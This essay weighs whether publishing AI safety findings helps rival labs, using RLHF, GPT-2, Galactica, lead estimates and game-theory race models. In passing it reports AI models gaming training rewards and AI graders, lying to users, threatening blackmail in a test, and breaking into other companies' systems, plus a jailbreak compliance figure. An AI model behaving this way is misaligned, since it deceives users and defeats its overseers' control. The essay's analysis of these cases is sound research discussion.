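Commenters on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* spent much of their argument on why ChatGPT succeeded. One critic gave most of the credit to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that other researchers would have adopted RLHF sooner or later.

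Each side had some evidence. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was hostile to some users in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially hopeless. But he was an outsider guessing at how it was trained, and Sydney could have gone wrong for other reasons.

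Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than one might expect from their argument. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to yearly investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks for the release, because he thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and that Microsoft and Google might start to race. He also thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Half would be four to eight weeks on his estimate and at most two weeks on Christiano's.

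Both men's figures were guesses made in early 2023, before anyone could know how large the investment would become. The figures also leave out reactions that could slow development. Another commenter suggested that sudden breakthroughs like ChatGPT could make the public more willing to support regulation.

### What a rival can build from a published fault

Other companies could copy RLHF because the papers described how to do it, including how many examples the contractors had written and how OpenAI had trained on them. A report that a model fails is much less useful to a competitor. Anthropic's blackmail study, for example, showed competitors that their own models might threaten an executive in a contrived situation. That gives them a good reason to run a test, but it doesn't help them train a model that writes better code.

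Some reports of faults do reveal more than this. Researchers recovered some of ChatGPT's training data by making it repeat the word "poem", and a competitor might want to know what OpenAI trains on. Anthropic also released the code for its blackmail scenarios, which other developers could use for training as well as testing. Training a model on those scenarios would probably make it blackmail less in them, but would not necessarily make it more capable.

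Knowing why a model went wrong is usually more useful to a rival than knowing that it did. When Anthropic described how Mythos Preview had learned to game its training rewards, it told other laboratories which mistakes to look for in their own training. If avoiding those mistakes saved a rival the three days of training that Anthropic lost, the rival would gain about a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent rate of progress. A laboratory that had been making them for months without noticing would gain more.

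A published fix can help a rival even more, since the rival can copy it without doing the research. The fix is also the part of the paper most likely to make the rival's model safer, so a laboratory can't always avoid speeding up rivals without removing much of the paper's safety benefit.

### The case for secrecy and the ten-to-one reply

Some people who worry about AI have argued on internet forums that safety researchers should keep most of their ideas private. They point out that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and with far more money. An insight into how models work can help both groups, but the larger group is better placed to use it. On this view, researchers need to learn to make AI safe before others learn to make it dangerous, so a paper that helps both groups may do harm overall.

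The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to study AI risk, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, according to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. The essay quotes someone from MIRI who later thought the institute had been too cautious. This person thought MIRI had too little evidence for its fear that its way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI.

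Opponents of secrecy reply with a calculation that assumes there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, the two groups are equally able, and progress is proportional to the number of people working on it. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance 10% faster. Safety papers should help capabilities less than that, since safety researchers are trying to do something else. Secrecy, meanwhile, might slow safety research by half, because researchers could no longer build on each other's work.

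To compare the two policies, suppose that AI reaches a dangerous level after ten years of capability work at its present speed, and count a year of safety research at its present speed as one unit.

| What happens | Years until the dangerous level | Units of safety research by then |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers publish everything, and capabilities advance 10% faster | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Safety researchers publish nothing, and their work slows by half | 10 | 5 |
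| They publish everything, including one result that makes capability work 20% faster for good | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| They withhold only that result, which costs 2% of safety research | 10 | 9.8 |
| They publish that result, but capability researchers would have found it a year later anyway | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The first two rows show the forum argument. Even with the largest spillover the calculation allows, publishing leaves time for nearly twice as much safety research as secrecy. Total secrecy would allow more safety research only if it slowed that research by less than about 9%. If the true spillover were 1%, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

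The third row shows how one unusually useful result can invalidate the 10% limit. That limit comes from counting safety researchers, but a good idea can make every capability researcher faster, however few people thought of it. Publishing everything is still better than total secrecy in this example, by 8.3 units to 5, but it is worse than publishing nearly everything and keeping back the one result that matters, as in the fourth row. The ten-to-one argument is therefore a good reason to reject general secrecy, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is safe to publish.

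In the last row, publication brings the result forward by only a year, so capabilities gain about ten weeks, and publishing and withholding are equally good. RLHF looks more like this case than like a permanent 20% gain. The critic's highest estimate of the speedup from ChatGPT as a whole is sixteen weeks, which would leave 9.7 years out of ten.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The 50% loss from secrecy is invented, like the other figures, and researchers could reduce it by sharing work privately. Adding people to a field usually brings diminishing gains, and capability researchers also need computing power, which would make the real spillover less than 10%. It could be more than 10% if safety researchers have better ideas than the average capability researcher. Units of safety research may also be the wrong thing to count. Ten slow years would give governments more time to pass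 laws than nine fast ones, and some advocates of secrecy think safety research depends on long chains of discoveries that take time however many people work on them. But some faults appear only in more capable models, so research in the early years may be worth less.

Researchers who want to withhold only the dangerous results must also recognise them in advance. In 2017 the evidence for RLHF came from Atari games and simulated robots, and few readers could have foreseen a product with 100 million users. A reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests a partial answer. If capability researchers are bound to discover an idea on the way to advanced AI, a safety researcher can keep it private, continue to work on what follows from it, and discuss it openly once someone else publishes it.

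That advice makes more sense for methods than for faults. If a safety researcher keeps quiet about a fault in someone else's model, the developer can't fix it. The essay similarly criticizes secrecy in general for keeping safety research from the people who build the most powerful models.

### Warnings that advertise

A warning can make a model more attractive if the danger comes from the model being good at something. Software companies would like a model that can find unknown security flaws, and so would criminals. But lying to users, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, gives nobody a reason to buy a model. So the worry that safety publications speed development up applies much more to reports of dangerous capabilities than to reports of misbehaviour.

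OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the classic case. On 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first released a version 8% of the full size, then larger ones in stages over the following months. It released the full model in November.

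The decision to withhold GPT-2 brought the model a great deal of publicity. According to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, there was a flurry of articles about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", and the withholding set the announcement apart more than the results did. Some people accused the company of generating hype. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

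Other researchers soon built similar models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists one called GROVER, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used it to study how to detect machine-written text, and they also withheld its largest versions. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew by August of five groups that had reproduced the full GPT-2, and it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released.

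It's hard to say how much of this copying the warning caused, because OpenAI announced the danger and the capability together. The capability alone would probably have prompted it. Google and others were already training larger and larger language models, and people who knew the field were impressed by what GPT-2 wrote. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier model's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's story about unicorns that spoke English. Withholding the model did give people a new reason to copy it, since anyone who wanted the full version had to build it. But the copies only reproduced what OpenAI already had, so they didn't advance the frontier.

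In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at cyberattack. This warning was more informative than OpenAI's in 2019 because it described something the model could already do, while OpenAI's was about what people might do with fluent text. Security companies could also learn from Anthropic's warning that the model would be useful to them.

If it was an advertisement, most customers could not buy the product until June. Amodei later complained that the delay had lost Anthropic part of its lead, which suggests that any publicity helped the company less than an ordinary release would have, though he has an interest in making Anthropic's restraint look like a sacrifice.

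There is no good evidence that the warning made rivals speed up either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested that spring, had cyber abilities, but OpenAI had probably been developing it since before Anthropic's announcement. Rivals already had commercial reasons to build models that were good with software, and a model that can repair code well is likely to be good at finding weaknesses in it. Rivals could have learned from the announcement how far ahead Anthropic was, but they would have learned that from a normal release too, perhaps more precisely, because they could have tried the model themselves.

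The effect on investors is even harder to judge. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, seven months after the warning, and by then investors also had the company's prospectus and several newer models to consider. Even if the warnings are meant as marketing, as some critics think, they may not attract investors.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 with an alarming warning and no product for ordinary users, and it attracted press coverage and a handful of copies. The company launched ChatGPT without a dramatic warning. The launch post listed faults such as plausible-sounding wrong answers, and the product was free for everyone. ChatGPT attracted 100 million users and, in the view of Christiano's critic, set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. It was also a much better model, which weakens the comparison, but the difference suggests that rivals and investors respond mainly to what a model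 can do and how many people use it, and that publishing its dangers adds little to that response.

### Faults that become selling points

Customers dislike many of the same faults that worry safety researchers. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time on tasks where it was supposed to use only the information provided, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. A business that wants summaries of its documents would pay more for InstructGPT. The extra income can buy computing power, so fixing such a fault may speed up capability work a year or two later even if it delays a release today.

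Any single repair probably has a small effect. Christiano estimated that it took 2% to 5% more investment across the industry to bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and few repairs could attract nearly that much. Some repairs, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, also cost money for as long as the model is in use.

A laboratory can also repair a fault and sell the better product without publishing the fault. Anthropic fixed its training environments months before it told anyone about them. Publication matters more for other companies, which can make the same repair in their own models, and for customers who would not have believed a private assurance. It can also put customers off if they hear about the fault but not the repair.

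In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano rejected the idea of slowing AI down by leaving such faults alone so that models stay unreliable and hard to sell. He argued that people would underestimate what the models could do, invest less for a while, and then invest very quickly once they realised their mistake. One commenter answered that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush. That would require rival companies to agree, and unreliable models can harm their users in the meantime.

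## Whether a slowdown at one laboratory gives rivals the lead

Without an agreement between rivals, a competitor may pass a laboratory that stops to repair a fault. People who oppose publishing damaging findings, or acting on them unilaterally, often cite this risk. The risk depends on how much time the laboratory loses, what its rivals do in the meantime and how far ahead it was. In late 2026, the leading American laboratories were so close that losing a few weeks could change their order, but the best American models were still months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

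### The lost-lead argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Publishing a finding delays the laboratory that publishes it.
2. The laboratory doesn't make up the lost time later.
3. Its rivals don't slow down.
4. Its lead is smaller than the time it loses.

If all four are true, the laboratory falls behind. In practice it may recover some of the time, and its rivals may slow down a little. A simple formula allows for both:

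new lead = old lead − (share of delay not recovered × delay) + rivals' own slowdown

Suppose a laboratory delays its next model by six weeks and never recovers 70% of that time, so it loses 4.2 weeks. If it was 17 weeks ahead of its closest rival, it still leads by 12.8 weeks, but if it was three weeks ahead, it falls 1.2 weeks behind. If the rival also slows down by two weeks, the laboratory that was three weeks ahead keeps a lead of 0.8 weeks.

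To measure the effect of publication rather than of the finding itself, we should include in the formula only the delay that publication adds. If repairs account for four of the six weeks and the laboratory would have made them in secret anyway, publication adds two weeks. A laboratory with a 3-week lead would still be 0.2 weeks ahead after secret repairs, but 1.2 weeks behind if it also published. Publication would then have lost it the lead, although the repairs caused most of the delay.

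The formula also assumes that both laboratories work at the same speed afterwards. That might not be true if being ahead helps a laboratory get further ahead.

### When only cautious laboratories respond

Scott Alexander worries that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies, which is a reason to expect the third premise to hold. When no law requires laboratories to act on a safety finding, a cautious laboratory still runs more tests, retrains models that fail them and perhaps turns down some profitable work, while a reckless one ignores the finding and moves ahead.

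Some people who make this argument think the gap would then keep growing. Investors would give more money to the faster company, and its better models would help it build the next ones. Eventually the cautious laboratory would be too far behind for its caution to matter. On this view, more safety research without regulation could leave the most advanced AI under the control of less careful companies than less research would. Its supporters usually want governments to enforce safety standards on every laboratory, not researchers to stop looking for faults.

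A dispute in February 2026 showed how quickly rivals can take work that a more cautious company gives up. After Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, the Trump administration cut ties with it. According to Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed.

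But Anthropic did not fall behind as a result. By the end of November it was earning more than OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026), and it had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. Investors didn't abandon Anthropic for its caution, though one company's success can't disprove the argument, especially as Anthropic sold popular coding tools.

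The laboratories are also hard to sort into cautious and reckless ones. OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026, and Anthropic failed to notice for months that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Murgia wrote that each company believes it should be the one to build powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher described the motive to her as "Fear that the next guy will do it even worse." OpenAI and Anthropic can't both be right that the other is more dangerous, but if both believe it, neither will want to slow down first.

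### How large the leads are

The gaps between the top American laboratories are small. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, September 2026) reported scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI was about seven weeks ahead. By late November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the two companies were level at the top of the index with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

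Even the September lead might not have been real, because Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for individual models released in 2025 were usually four to eight points wide. The leader also depends on the kind of work. Lee found that Astra held the record in mathematics but was three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The Decoder reported that the top position on the index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. So a laboratory that loses first place after pausing might well have lost it anyway.

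Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that closed models, which the public can't download, have been four months ahead of open-weight ones since January 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three. The true gap is probably larger because laboratories don't always release their best models, as Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* pointed out. The gap also varies with the test. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

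The open-weight gap does not measure how far China is behind, though people sometimes use it as an estimate, because a model is open-weight if its developer releases the weights, wherever the developer works. OpenAI, an American company, released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, while the Chinese company Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max. Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping more of their best models closed. If they do, the best open-weight model will no longer show how good the best Chinese model is. And if an American company released a very strong open-weight model, the gap would shrink without any Chinese laboratory having caught up.

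Epoch AI's direct comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. This average covers a longer period than the four-month estimate for open-weight models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how far open-weight models are ahead of Chinese ones.

The table applies the six-week delay from the example above to each of these gaps, assuming that the followers don't slow down.

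| Leader and follower | Lead before the delay | Lead after losing 4.2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | About 0 weeks | About 4 weeks behind |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 7 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| Closed over open-weight models | About 17 weeks | About 13 weeks |
| Closed over open-weight models in cyber abilities | 26 to 30 weeks | 22 to 26 weeks |
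| American over Chinese models | About 30 weeks | About 26 weeks |

The last three rows apply only if every leading American laboratory loses the time. If Anthropic alone stopped for six weeks, the American lead would stay the same because of OpenAI's models. China's position is therefore much more relevant to the debate about a national law or a joint pause than to one laboratory's decision to publish. Even if each delay set every American laboratory back 4.2 weeks, it would take about seven delays to use up a 30-week lead.

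The rivals that worry people most, Chinese laboratories, are too far behind to benefit from a short slowdown, which weakens the argument against one. Anthropic reported in its paper on China that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on selling them chips, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures. But if the figures are right, a short pause at Anthropic would most likely benefit OpenAI or Google, whose safety practices are much closer to its own.

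### Meta's withdrawal of Galactica

On 15 November 2022, Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users soon posted examples of fluent nonsense, including an encyclopedia article about bears in space and invented papers credited to real scientists. Researchers warned that readers could mistake such text for real science. Meta took the demonstration down after two days, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT 13 days later.

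OpenAI was already ahead of Meta when Galactica was criticised, so the criticism didn't give OpenAI the lead. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that summer. Even if Meta had left Galactica online, it would probably not have attracted an audience comparable to ChatGPT's, because it was a specialised tool without the conversational training that made ChatGPT easy to use.

Criticism ended Galactica's public demonstration, but it didn't stop Meta's research. Other researchers could still download the model's weights, and in February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of general language models. The criticism may have made Meta's managers more nervous about the next demonstration, but there is no sign that it delayed their models.

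The case better supports the idea that companies respond differently to the same fault. ChatGPT also made things up, as OpenAI admitted at launch, but OpenAI kept it online. In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Google and Meta had a lot to lose by releasing systems that invent facts. If he was right, Meta withdrew because it had a large business and a reputation to protect. A small company might have carried on even if its staff worried more about safety.

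### OpenAI's position after its pauses

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and for 11 days in September. By late November, Anthropic led some rankings, and many users disliked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models. This sequence suggests that the pauses lost OpenAI its lead, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

But the pauses were too short to explain much of this. Together they lasted 25 days, in which the best models normally gain about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because some training continued. GPT-6 Astra still took first place when it came out in September, after the summer pause. Losing all 11 days of the later pause would account for about 0.4 points of the 2-point lead that OpenAI had lost by late November. This estimate leaves out OpenAI's stricter security, which could have slowed its researchers for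 longer than the pauses did.

The rankings of the other companies don't show a simple link between pausing and losing the lead either. Google, which is not known to have paused, reached the top of a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic had itself paused some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

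OpenAI still led on at least one measure. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its test of economically valuable work, but found it poor at software engineering.

Users complained mainly about the model's judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi wrote that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. It also seemed too good at producing answers that an AI grader would score highly. The media company Every, which tries new models on its staff's everyday work, reported that "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2" and complained that it stopped too early on coding projects. Altman admitted that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models pleasant to use.

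The pauses could have contributed to GPT-6.2's poor reception, since more training time might have improved the model's judgement. GPT-6.2 may also have kept some of the tendencies that led OpenAI to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case, one fault in training could have caused both the safety problem and the poor reception.

The cancellation may have cost OpenAI sales, since it had no new top model in October while Google was releasing Gemini 4. The Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, and had not grown for two months. People familiar with the matter blamed this largely on GPT-6.2.

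That can't easily explain the whole two months. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* still used GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best model in its comparisons, so GPT-6.2 had probably not come out yet. At least half of the flat period had passed by then. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and productivity tools, so Anthropic's commercial advantage began before the pauses.

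The revenue figures conflict. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company ended September with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had put its recurring revenue near $70 billion on 29 September. Revenue can't have fallen by more than a quarter in a day, so either one figure is wrong or the two measure different things. Revenue would appear to have collapsed by November if compared with the Axios figure, but would appear unchanged if compared with Friar's.

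### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Fear of losing the lead has also affected the rules that laboratories write for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants before it builds or releases more capable models. In February 2026, partly because of competitors, Anthropic weakened the policy's promise to halt, so that the promise no longer applied if the company lacked a significant lead.

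This makes sense for a company that believes its rivals are less safe. A pause would shorten a 17-week lead, but with only a 3-week lead it might put a less safe rival in front. But when the top companies are level, none has a significant lead, so if they all followed the same rule, they could all continue past the point where each would have preferred everyone to stop. Anthropic didn't use the exception that autumn, when it delayed its next model even though its released models were only level with OpenAI's.

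Anthropic's *2028* gives another reason for wanting a lead, arguing that close competition with Chinese laboratories would push companies to release products without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. This suggests that a pause could make later caution harder by using up the lead. It could equally be a reason to pause while the lead is still large, since a lead doesn't improve safety if the company never uses it for safety work.

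The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

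The reasoning works best for misuse, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with cyberattacks if criminals can already get that help from a rival's model. The reasoning works much less well for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a break-in by OpenAI's agents is just as harmful even if a rival's agents have broken into another company.

Under the clause, research critical of a rival could also lead OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards. Suppose Google DeepMind researchers proved that a competitor had released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. They might hope to make the competitor improve, but OpenAI could use their paper as evidence to justify relaxing its own rules. After the July attack on Hugging Face, however, OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for other companies.

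### Shared faults, reciprocity and computing power

Rivals may have the same fault and need to repair it too, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Such a disclosure can even increase the publisher's lead. Suppose it did not delay OpenAI any further, because the repairs were needed anyway, but set Anthropic back one week (an invented figure). Under the formula, OpenAI's lead would then be a week longer than if it had stayed silent.

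Rivals don't always respond to a fault their own systems share. For example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT soon after Meta withdrew Galactica. A rival that copies a published fix also loses less time than the laboratory that published it.

Rivals might also slow down because a competitor has done so. In the example with a 3-week lead, the rival would have to lose only 1.2 weeks, less than the whole delay, for the two laboratories to finish at the same time. Some people want a leading laboratory to stop alone for a few months and invite the others to join. They argue that giving up income would convince politicians and competitors that the danger is real. Others reply that a company can do this only once and should wait until more researchers elsewhere are ready to follow.

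There was plenty of agreement in 2026 but much less visible slowing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September essay. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that new products kept arriving in early October, including a cheaper Claude model and a workplace agent from Google. These releases don't prove that the companies were developing more capable models as fast as before, but they don't suggest much restraint either. Anthropic's summer halt followed the discovery of its own incidents, so it was not a response to restraint by a rival.

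Computing power may matter more to the lead than a few weeks of training. Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient for developing AI and cited an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. A six-week pause wouldn't change that ratio. Growth in computing power can also help a laboratory recover lost time. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. At a fourfold rate, spending rises by about 17% in six weeks, so a training run delayed that long could start with more computing power.

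However, more computing power doesn't guarantee the lead. Epoch AI (2026) judged that Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in coding tools the following year. A laboratory with less computing power can take the lead with better methods or a better choice of product, so a rival short of chips might still be able to take advantage of a pause.

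## What models and experiments say about disclosure in a race

Whether a laboratory loses its lead by pausing depends partly on what its rivals do, and a publication can change that by changing what they believe. It can show them how capable the publisher's models are, how dangerous the technology is, or both. A rival that learns it is three months behind has a reason to hurry, but evidence that models like its own could cause a disaster gives it a reason to slow down.

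Many publications contain information about both a danger and a developer's progress. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos was too good at cyberattacks for general release, its rivals learned about the danger and about Anthropic's progress.

Researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. They have reached different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities, mostly because a firm can respond to what it learns about a rival's progress in some models but not in others.

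### When knowing who is ahead makes a race riskier

The best-known model in which knowledge is harmful comes from "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.6 would score 0.9, and if it won, there would be a 40% chance of disaster.

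Suppose two teams each think that losing would be as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Solving the model gives the following risks.

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

With no information, both teams choose complete safety. If one team reduced its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%, but it would then face a 10% chance of disaster, so the reduction isn't worthwhile.

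When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader risks being overtaken if its safety level exceeds its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a higher safety level, the other team can drop all precautions and overtake it. So a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.05 means 95%. In this model, disclosure is most dangerous when it reveals that the race is close, and it makes the race completely safe when it reveals a lead of 1 or more.

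The result depends on the range of capabilities. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the three risks would be 50%, 67% and 67%, so learning the rival's capability would not change the risk on average.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager doubted the model because leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety. They objected to its assumption that the more capable team always wins. Their version adds a "decisiveness" parameter, which sets how much capability matters relative to luck. At zero, each side is equally likely to win regardless of capability, and as the parameter rises, the more capable side wins more often.

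They found that when decisiveness is low, the race is perfectly safe whatever the two sides know, because cutting corners brings too little advantage to justify the risk. When decisiveness is moderate, the race is most dangerous if each side knows only its own capability, since a side may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. Publishing capabilities makes the race safer in that case. Public knowledge is the most dangerous arrangement only when the race is highly decisive. In the 2016 model, too, public knowledge can be the most dangerous arrangement.

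Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, the loser has more reason to be careful. But each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution and is tempted to leave safety to the other. The second effect was stronger in their model, so overall risk rose.

Whether disclosing capabilities is harmful therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. In 2026 the race did not look very decisive, since a model typically topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for only about seven weeks. But the first laboratory to automate its own research might gain a lasting advantage. If so, publishing capabilities could become more dangerous as that point approached, even if it had been harmless before.

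### When pacing pays better than racing

In these models each side chooses once, so it can't slow down in return for a rival's restraint or speed up to punish a broken promise. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

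Four other quantities matter:

- *λ* is the hazard rate above the threshold.
- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- *β*, which is smaller than *α*, is the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability.
- *r* is the discount rate, which sets how much less a firm values later profits than earlier ones.

Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but the main result is easiest to see with a constant hazard. Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*), and they face no risk. If both race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Per unit of current profit, the two policies are worth:

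pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate appears in both and cancels, which leaves:

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, so pacing is worthwhile when the hazard is at least as large as that growth.

Suppose that *g* is 0.5, so safety can keep up with development at half speed, and that *α* − *β* is 0.2, so profits would grow by about 20% a year if both firms raced. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Suppose also that both firms believe the hazard is 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster in a year. With a discount rate of 0.3, racing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and pacing is worth 5, so both firms prefer to race.

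A publication then convinces both firms that the hazard is 0.15, about a 14% chance in a year. Pacing is still worth 5 years of profit, but racing is now worth only 4. The technology hasn't changed, but both firms would now be better off if both slowed down. This is the clearest way a damaging finding could slow an entire field without any law.

A finding that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.02 to 0.08 would make racing less valuable but would not change which policy they preferred. A series of publications could therefore appear to have no effect until one raised the estimate past the cutoff.

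Safety research can also change the cutoff. If published methods sped up safety work and raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoff would fall to 0.04, and firms would do better by pacing even at the original hazard of 0.05. Pacing would also slow them less, since they could advance at 80% of full speed. But a repair that lowered the hazard from 0.15 to 0.05 without changing *g* would make racing attractive again. A publication that reports both a fault and its repair could therefore first encourage firms to slow down and then remove their reason to.

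The firms also need to be reasonably close to the threshold. If they have already passed it, their existing models remain risky until safety catches up, even if they pause. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would do better to wait if safety needed less than about a year to catch up. If it needed longer, the lost growth and continuing risk would make racing the better choice. A finding that current models are already far too dangerous could therefore fail to slow firms that care only about profit.

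### Why both firms may keep racing

Even when both firms would prefer to slow down together, neither can make that happen alone. If one slows and the other keeps racing, the racing firm sets the frontier and both remain exposed to the same hazard, so the slower firm gives up profit without becoming any safer.

A firm that is ahead has a little more power, because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up. But if the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. In an example Fudenberg and Koh worked through, waiting was worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing from the start was worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough for a profit-maximising firm to race.

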